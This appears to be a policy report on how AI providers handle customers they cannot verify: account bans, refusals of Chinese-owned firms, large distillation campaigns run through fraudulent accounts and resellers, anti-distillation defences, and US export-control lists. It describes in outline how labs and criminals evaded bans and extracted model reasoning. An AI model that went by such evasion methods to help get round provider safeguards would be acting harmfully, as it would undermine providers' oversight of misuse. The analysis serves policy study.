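Some of these bans came before much harm was done. The data center campaign drew little genuine engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own activity. Letting its operators in and banning them later did the public almost no harm, and OpenAI learned how they worked.

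Other bans came too late to matter much. The Malian system runs on its own computers with a different AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work but not the surveillance. A ban also could not recover the roughly 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, that the French-speaking hacker had already copied from one site. By then the hacker had also built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name.

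The operator of the virus research platform returned within days of being banned. Within weeks, they had new subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The platform's scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that used zero data retention. Anthropic is still banning related accounts as it finds them. A ban does little if the user can replace the account within days, which is the best argument for linking accounts to verified identities.

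Banning an account may also remove only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian group behind a fake research center in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 on a six-category scale of how far influence operations spread. But the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, so it may have lost little more than help with writing when the accounts were banned. The center's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Any of them could have shown a genuine ID and honestly said that they needed the model for research.

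### What follows for each default

The enforcement reports include only cases that the provider found. They leave out attackers who succeeded without being detected and people who were deterred by an ID request. Companies also choose what to publish, and they benefit from looking vigilant. The reports can therefore show that a particular kind of misuse happens and how a check might fail, but not how common that misuse is or whether open sign-up with later bans catches most of it.

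Evidence from outside a provider's logs fills a little of this gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on investigations of real break-ins by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed a criminal had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. It may have stopped a planned mass attack by finding the code first. Investigators who start from victims can find misuse that no model provider noticed, but may not be able to tell which model the attacker used or how the attacker got access to it.

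Default allow looks reasonable where the first harm is likely to be small or easy to reverse. That covers most propaganda that nobody reads and much ordinary use of weaker models. Default allow also looks better if filters limit what people can do before anyone catches them, as they did with the bird flu researcher. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging for Fable, which anyone in a supported region can use. But Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and attackers may have needed more time.

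Some evidence suggests that default deny can protect the most capable models. The Russian-speaking criminal who hijacked identity checks also tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen approaches and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, and Anthropic says that every attempt to reach the model failed. This is only one case, and a successful attack might never have come to light. It also suggests that attackers will target companies that already have access to a restricted model, so those partners' security matters as well as their intentions.

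Anthropic's firmest conclusion is about biology. Its classifiers allowed two researchers to work on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic argues that no filter can reliably detect an expert's intent in such work, and that trusted access programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The argument is sound but incomplete. Approval would have to depend on more than a plausible project and an institution's endorsement, since both researchers had plausible projects and worked on state-supported programs that could presumably have vouched for them.

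Anthropic therefore also wants to keep some record of what approved scientists do. Records matter just as much for open accounts, as the virus research platform shows. Its users avoided leaving the logs Anthropic would need to recognize a pattern, and investigators found them only because a classifier happened to block one grant application. A provider that gives strangers open access and keeps no records of what they do has very little to base a later ban on.

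## Refusing customers by country and ownership: the case of China

Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell model access to customers in China, whatever the customer's purpose. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies in other countries if Chinese firms control them. These default refusals are the broadest that either company practices, because they cover all its models.

### How a country stands in for a purpose

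A provider rarely knows what a new customer will do, but it usually has some idea where the customer is. Under a country rule, the provider uses location as a proxy for purpose. To justify this, it needs to believe that some people in the country work for a hostile state, that it can't tell which ones, and that serving them would do more harm than serving everyone else there would do good. It doesn't need to believe that most people in the country mean harm.

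Anthropic went further when it announced its ownership rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), arguing that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If that is right, checking a customer's present purpose would not help much. A Shanghai firm that makes hospital software could describe its product truthfully and pass every check, and state security could still order it to share data a year later.

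This is a serious argument for refusing access to a model that can break into company networks. It is much weaker for a small model that a restaurant chain uses to translate menus, since an official who took over the chain's account would gain almost nothing. Yet Anthropic applies the same country rule to its weakest models as to Fable.

Anthropic's other reasons explain this breadth better. It feared that Chinese companies would distill Claude and use it to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. A competitor can learn from a model's answers to harmless questions, so a rule against competitors has to cover harmless uses too. The country rule is therefore partly a guess about misuse and partly a refusal to help a rival, and evidence that a customer's purpose is good is relevant only to the risk of misuse.

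### From blocking traffic to checking owners

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on July 9. Those countries included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the policy already existed and that OpenAI was now enforcing it. A spokeswoman described the change as "additional steps" against traffic from places where OpenAI did not support access, but this description gave no reason for the policy.

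A block based on where a request comes from does not reach a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic closed that gap on September 4, 2025, by barring any organization whose ownership means it is controlled from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The rule covers companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a region. OpenAI had limited sales to China a year earlier, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first such limit by a US AI company. Anthropic's rule was new because it considered ownership. It could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

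Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a game studio in Singapore. Anthropic would refuse the studio even if everyone who worked there were Singaporean. If the Beijing company owned 40%, the studio would fall below the majority threshold, but Anthropic might still refuse it, because it gives majority ownership only as one example of control. If the Beijing company instead owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the studio, its share of the studio is 36%, yet it can choose who runs both. Anthropic did not explain how it would count ownership through such a chain.

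The 50% test counts only ownership by companies, so it doesn't cover a Paris startup owned by a Chinese engineer who lives there. The US government's June 2026 order would have covered that engineer because it was based on nationality. Anthropic's current policy, in force since November 12, 2026, still bases eligibility on location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). However, some users say they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, and others told Meduza (2026) that they lost theirs after showing a Russian one.

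### What Chinese laboratories did anyway

If Anthropic's account is right, these rules failed their best test, because they did not keep out the companies that Anthropic had most wanted to exclude. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a month, so a single account might not have looked strange.

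The accounts stood out because they sent so many similar prompts. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write a similar prompt, but they would not send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

To link the accounts to particular companies, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata, and the servers behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their activity, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly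 half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The quick switch to a better model is weak evidence, since any keen customer might do that. The links to named staff are much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic holds the underlying data. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai points out that the company used the same announcement to argue for US export controls on chips.

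After February, either the campaigns grew or Anthropic found more of them. In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five. The table compares these counts with the February figures. Because the periods differ so much in length, the last column divides each later count by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
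|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | | |

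The Alibaba case shows how uncertain these counts are. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic's count for an overlapping period was five times as high. Alibaba may have increased its activity over the summer, or Anthropic may have missed most of the campaign at first. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

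The ownership rule had a more basic problem. Anthropic has to know who owns a customer to apply it, and customers can lie about their owners. According to the September report, MiniMax set up a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

Anthropic was right to worry about the military, too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with military ties had used outputs from American models. Members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. At a university with close links to the weapons industry, researchers used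 Claude 3 Haiku to make training data for a system that monitors social media. Both American models were small or old, so the researchers were not using frontier models, but they were the sort of people a country rule is meant to exclude.

The Alibaba case shows that a company with enough money and patience could get millions of answers a day from a provider that had refused to serve it. Refusal may still have made a difference, since nobody knows how much Alibaba would have taken under an ordinary contract.

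### The US advisory and the Chinese replies

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

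The advisory is useful because it covers several American providers, whereas Anthropic can only see its own traffic, but some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or confused the dates. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about exactly who copied what and when, but it does little to weaken the general charge, which Anthropic had already made with more evidence.

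China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in Chengdu that month. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

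The officials are right that distillation is standard. American laboratories distill their own models to make cheaper ones, and the technique is not illegal in itself. US export controls did not cover it either, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors, so the complaint is mainly about fraud and broken contracts.

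The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows that distillation is widespread, but neither that review nor the published counts of exchanges is enough to determine how much of a model's ability came from it.

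Neither answer is reassuring for a provider deciding whether to refuse a whole country. If Washington is right, the country rules failed where it mattered most. If the developers are right, Chinese companies would have done much of their catching up anyway, and even a perfect block would have delayed them less than its supporters hoped.

A block may also need to be almost perfect to work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for one difficult answer and reuse it many times. In November 2024, four months after OpenAI's block began, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model with about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1, which they expanded into 10,750 examples in two languages. Even if the researchers got the answers from somebody else's collection, 5,000 is few enough that stopping 99% of the traffic from China might not have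 prevented the project.

### Resellers and their ordinary customers

The laboratories mostly got access through resellers. These services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", open large numbers of accounts under false identities and sell access to people whom the provider refuses. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

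Those unrelated customers help pay for the network, and their ordinary requests help hide the laboratories' traffic. Many presumably want Claude for homework or programming and would buy it directly if they could. By refusing them, Anthropic and OpenAI may have given the resellers a much larger market than a handful of laboratories could provide.

Some resellers save their ordinary customers' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories, according to Anthropic's September report. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought this way. A laboratory can therefore collect Claude's answers without opening an account, and those answers may include ones given to a student who got around the block for help with an essay.

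People who gave up on Claude could still end up using it. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, was unknowingly using Claude when they asked for an analysis of surveillance of a particular person.

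Anthropic could take customers away from resellers by selling directly to ordinary Chinese users and checking their identities well. Most of these users would then have no reason to pay a stranger for a shared account. But laboratories' accounts would be harder to detect among millions of genuine Chinese ones, and some account holders would rent theirs out. No provider has published evidence on which effect would be larger.

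### Those who complied

It is much harder to find out what happened to developers who obeyed the rules, because those who closed their accounts and moved elsewhere left no traffic to count.

In 2024, OpenAI's block threatened many startups in mainland China that had built products on its API, according to Zhang (2024) in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, a column in the state-owned China Daily. Chinese model makers, including Zhipu, posted notices inviting those developers to switch. Many developers had already been reaching OpenAI through proxies and servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, and some probably continued to do so.

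One developer who tried to comply could not tell which of their several API keys had prompted OpenAI's warning about traffic from an unsupported region. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support team said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was an app that ran on the network company Cloudflare's servers and produced about 5% of the developer's traffic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. An app's maker may have a few users in China without knowing it.

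There is even less evidence about foreign subsidiaries. Neither Anthropic nor its critics seem to have published how many firms lost access under the ownership rule, or how many of those were doing ordinary work. For example, a Chinese-owned carmaker's plant in Hungary that used Claude to translate safety manuals would lose access along with Alibaba's research team.

Enforcement became stricter in the fall of 2026. In September, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a wave of Claude bans among customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in China (*独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*). Heavy use on a Sunday reportedly exposed some accounts registered in Singapore. That Sunday was a working day in China, to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday, but not in Singapore. However, a Singaporean supplier that keeps the same hours as its Chinese clients would show much the same pattern.

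In October, users in Hong Kong and Russia lost access to Claude even through VPNs, according to Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude*. 袁's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese journalist's history of Claude bans, describes people trading accounts, sharing appeal templates, and studying which time zones and languages might attract attention. One user had been careful for more than a year, at first writing to Claude only in English, but Anthropic closed the account because it thought the user was under 18.

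So some ordinary people still got access, but they paid for a service they could lose at any moment, which does not work for a business that needs reliable access.

Nobody has measured how many customers switched to Chinese models. The absence of American services spurred the growth of Chinese ones, according to an AFP story in Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). This seems likely, because Chinese companies had a huge market without their strongest competitors. If so, the refusals helped fund some of the companies Anthropic wanted to hold back.

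### Raising the cost of access

The country rules made access harder. Alibaba needed thousands of false accounts, a way to disguise its location, and replacements whenever Anthropic caught it. But the rules may not have made access more expensive. According to the US agencies, Chinese companies saved money on their campaigns by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and resellers sometimes use stolen cards.

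Extra effort deters people most when they have little to gain. A company that might save a year of research will assign a few engineers to getting around the restrictions. A dentist in Chengdu who wants help with patient leaflets will probably use a Chinese model instead. The evasion that Anthropic has documented came overwhelmingly, by volume, from large, well-funded companies, although its investigators were also looking for those companies. Most of the people evading the restrictions may well be ordinary users of resellers. The restrictions most reliably keep out people who follow the rules, including businesses whose lawyers would never approve a false account.

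Safeguards that depend on behavior seem to have done more against distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought were less well protected. However, the US agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable.

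In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures to protect Claude's written reasoning had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a model scored 80.4% on a standard test of fixing software bugs when Anthropic trained it on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% when Anthropic trained it only on summaries of that reasoning. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a method attackers had used to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits.

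These measures apply in every country and do not require Anthropic to know who the customer is. They do inconvenience honest customers, some of whom had to change their software. The classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but Anthropic has resumed charging for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so a few customers pay for harmless requests that were blocked by mistake. Still, having one request in a thousand blocked harms a programmer much less than losing the whole service.

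The US agencies' three main recommendations also concern behavior. They advise companies to detect suspicious patterns, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The last is risky because, while a customer Anthropic refuses at least knows it, an honest researcher with unusual prompts could get worse answers for months and never learn why.

A provider also has to be willing to enforce its rules. 袁 reports that Anthropic's prospectus attributes about 5 to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found in violation of its policies or commercial terms. 袁 estimates this revenue at roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumes that Chinese users contributed a good part of it, though the prospectus figure covers violations of every kind. Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue from distillers.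 A provider with less money might check its customers less carefully, and the laboratories would then use that provider instead.

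## How US export control treats buyers it cannot check

Export officials dealt with buyers whose purpose they couldn't confirm long before AI companies did. An American firm that ships a centrifuge abroad may not know whether the buyer will use it to make vaccines or weapons, and the government often doesn't know either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office behind the June order against Anthropic's models, has rules for this situation. Unlike Anthropic's country rule, they include a status for buyers between free sale and refusal.

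### End-use checks

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using American goods as declared. BIS can do this before it grants an export license or after the goods arrive.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which looked at exports that might end up in Russia or Belarus, describes how the bureau checks buyers. Analysts search shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer visits, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody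 could find its office.

Officers carried out 676 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they failed to get an answer more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. BIS picked these shipments because they looked risky, so the figures don't describe foreign buyers in general.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 came before a license decision. The other 1,786 came after delivery, too late to stop the shipment, though a bad result could affect the buyer's next order. BIS also processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it examines far more buyers on paper than in person.

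Visits are especially rare in China. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. The Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 selected checks over five years and found that BIS had not carried out 23 of them. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year, and BIS managers learned of this from the auditors.

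### The Unverified List

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot complete a check on a foreign buyer for reasons outside the US government's control, it may add the buyer to its Unverified List. The regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* (eCFR), gives three examples: the buyer cannot show what happened to the goods, officials cannot confirm that the buyer exists, or the buyer's government prevents a visit. BIS does not need evidence that the buyer did anything wrong.

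American companies can still sell to a listed buyer, but they cannot use license exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a license. If the goods need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the buyer declares the end use, the end user and the destination country, and promises not to use the goods or pass them on in ways the rules prohibit. In the same statement, the buyer agrees to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the past five years.

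A dishonest buyer can sign this statement as easily as an honest one. But it is more useful than a checkbox on a sign-up form, because the signer must have the authority to bind the company and agrees to a later inspection.

To get off the list, a party writes to BIS with evidence that it is legitimate and reliable. BIS removes the party after completing a check. If the party's government won't cooperate, BIS may accept another form of proof.

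BIS often left unverified buyers off the list. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia audit led to a listing. Listing is optional, but for 19 of the checks, staff told the auditors that they should have nominated the buyer and hadn't. One of these companies had ignored the request for a check and had no location in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

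### The Entity List

To add a party to its stricter list, the Entity List, BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for listing | BIS could not confirm that the party is legitimate and reliable | Specific facts point to a threat or a significant risk |
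| Effect on sales | No license exceptions, and a signed statement for goods that need no license | A license requirement, often for everything under US export rules |
| License applications | Judged under the ordinary rules | Often presumptively denied |
| Removal | BIS completes a check or accepts other proof | A committee of several departments agrees unanimously |

Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. How often they make exceptions depends on the administration. BIS says it granted 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, while the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 in its whole term.

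Some companies were added to the Entity List partly for evading checks. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accused AR Sales, an Indian company, of diverting or trying to divert American goods to Russia, and of "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" that undermined checks. The same rule added three Chinese biotechnology companies because of the risk that they would supply a military medical academy. A company can also be listed because of what its government does, rather than its own conduct or connections.

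### When a government blocks the check

On October 7, 2022, BIS adopted a policy for cases where a government prevents it from checking a buyer. If the government's inaction delays a check for 60 days, BIS generally starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS is due to move the buyer to the Entity List, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. For parties already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on October 7, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

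BIS also amended the Entity List regulation to say that a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The law firm Paul Hastings objected in *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens* that this lets BIS list a company solely because of its government's actions, and that the company will struggle to contest the listing.

A company can fairly object that it can't order a ministry to schedule a visit. But goods can go missing from a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) isn't allowed to inspect, whoever is at fault. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) reports that Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, said the aim was to prevent the diversion of American technology.

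The policy was also meant to pressure governments, and it seems to have worked better on China than on Russia. In December 2022, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties and one Pakistani party from the Unverified List after confirming that they were legitimate, and moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because of blocked checks (Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022)). Axelrod said in *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) that the policy "is yielding results". That is probably right, although BIS had cleared nine Chinese parties on the day it announced the policy, so some checks in China were already succeeding. Russia had less reason to cooperate because BIS was already refusing it licenses for many goods.

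### A laboratory supplier, from listing to either outcome

Suppose a company in Shanghai imports American instruments for analyzing proteins and sells them to hospitals. On March 1, BIS asks to visit. The company agrees, but the Chinese government doesn't schedule the visit. On April 30, after 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. The instruments' American manufacturer can no longer use license exceptions to ship to the company, and it needs a signed statement from the company before shipping it items that don't require a license.

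If the government allows a visit in May, the officer will ask where the instruments went. Since the supplier has sold most of them, it will need invoices and delivery records. If BIS can verify these, it can take the company off the list. Something similar may have happened to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry, which BIS listed on October 7, 2022 and removed 70 days later. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the rule that listed it along with 30 other Chinese parties, doesn't identify which parties' checks their government had delayed. BIS had cleared about a third of the 31 by that December.

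If there is still no visit by June 29, the supplier is due to go on the Entity List. On the terms BIS gave the nine Russian parties, its American manufacturer would need a license to sell it any item under US export rules, even a simple spare part, and BIS would refuse the license. Getting off the list would take a unanimous committee vote. The only difference between the two versions is the government's decision about the visit, since the supplier has behaved the same way in both.

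Passing a check does not guarantee sales either. In December 2022, BIS confirmed that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was legitimate and removed it from the Unverified List. At the same time, it put the company on the Entity List, which restricts sales by American firms, for reasons unrelated to blocked checks.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The two 60-day periods seem to be unchanged. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions no revision to them, and as of August 2026 the Unverified List regulation still provided for listing buyers when a government obstructs checks on them.

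The latest update to the Unverified List appears to be from April 2025, when BIS added 18 parties and removed five, according to Mondaq's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List*. Six of the new parties were in Finland, one was in Italy and one was in the United Kingdom, so BIS lists buyers it cannot verify even when they are in friendly countries. The previous update, in October 2024, added eight parties and removed two (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to Eight Entities Added to Unverified List*).

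BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). They warn that a list that stops growing loses value because smuggling networks keep finding new intermediaries. One company, Tenco, changed its name twice after BIS listed it, much as banned API customers return under new accounts. On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand amid concern that advanced chips were being diverted through Southeast Asia (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026).

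In September 2025, BIS also extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. Koren and Spicher say this Affiliates Rule added an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. The government suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. Anthropic announced its own ownership rule in September 2025 and still applies it. The truce presumably didn't reduce the risk from listed companies' subsidiaries, so BIS's restrictions do not always track the risk.

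### What carries over to API access

Whether or not answering a prompt counts as an export, AI companies could adopt a similar middle status. A provider that can't confirm a customer's purpose could keep serving them with standard safeguards, but not offer them zero data retention, and ask for a signed statement of use. OpenAI's organization verification already works a little like this, since customers who fail keep their existing access. But OpenAI's staff can't override a result, while BIS can accept other proof when its usual check is impossible.

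Providers could also copy the distinction between "unverified" and "unfavorable". A provider loses useful information if it records a passport its software can't read the same way as a forged one.

The visits themselves would not work for checking how customers use AI models, because an officer can't inspect what someone did with a model's answer last month the way they can count centrifuges in a laboratory. API customers also number in the millions, and at BIS's 2025 pace, visiting one million of them would take more than 500 years.

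Logs partly make up for this. A provider can scan every request it is allowed to see, while BIS visits the buyer for about one in 10,000 shipments to China. Logs also record ordinary use, whereas a buyer who gets notice of a visit can prepare for it. But logs don't show what a customer does with an answer after it leaves the API, while an officer in the laboratory can at least see the equipment in use.

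A provider can cut off a customer within seconds, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't disable a centrifuge after it has been shipped to Shanghai. This is a reason to be more lenient with an API customer whose purpose is unconfirmed than with an equipment buyer in the same position, as long as the model's first few answers can't do serious harm.

AI companies would find it much harder to copy the pressure that export control puts on governments. China had a reason to let US officials in when dozens of its companies and institutes risked losing American goods. A ministry is unlikely to change its procedures because OpenAI refused one programmer, so copying the 60-day deadlines would mostly punish the programmer.

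Of the 94 unverified buyers in the Russia audit, BIS failed to add 15 even to its internal watch list, which flags license applications for closer review. An AI company could avoid this failure fairly easily by having its software restrict an account whenever a check goes unfinished.

### Customer identification by cloud companies

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, but the identity requirement rested on an older order. Commerce does not seem to have finalized the proposal.

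Even if it had, the rule would probably not have covered an ordinary model API. It targeted services where customers run software they choose on rented machines, which API customers don't do.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule BIS issued in November 2026, requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or certain other countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

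The US export license requirement for data centers applies only above the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A startup that sends a few thousand prompts a day uses far less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ID checks for ordinary API customers therefore still seem to be voluntary.

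## Legitimate users whose papers are hard to check

An ID check works well for a programmer in Ohio with a driver's license, but it can fail for an equally honest one who has no license or whose license nobody can confirm. Other people have valid papers from a country the provider doesn't serve, run a company that appears in no online register, or have good reasons not to write down what they are working on. None of this is much evidence that they mean harm, but a provider that uses default deny may refuse them all.

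### Missing papers and papers nobody can confirm

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, down from 850 million in 2021. More than half are children with no birth registration. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have ID, but the figure is below 70% in nine countries there. Men in Niger are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have ID.

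Getting a first ID often requires other documents. In low-income countries, 46% of adults without ID cited this requirement as a reason they had none, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. Almost as many said that the office was too far away or that an ID cost too much.

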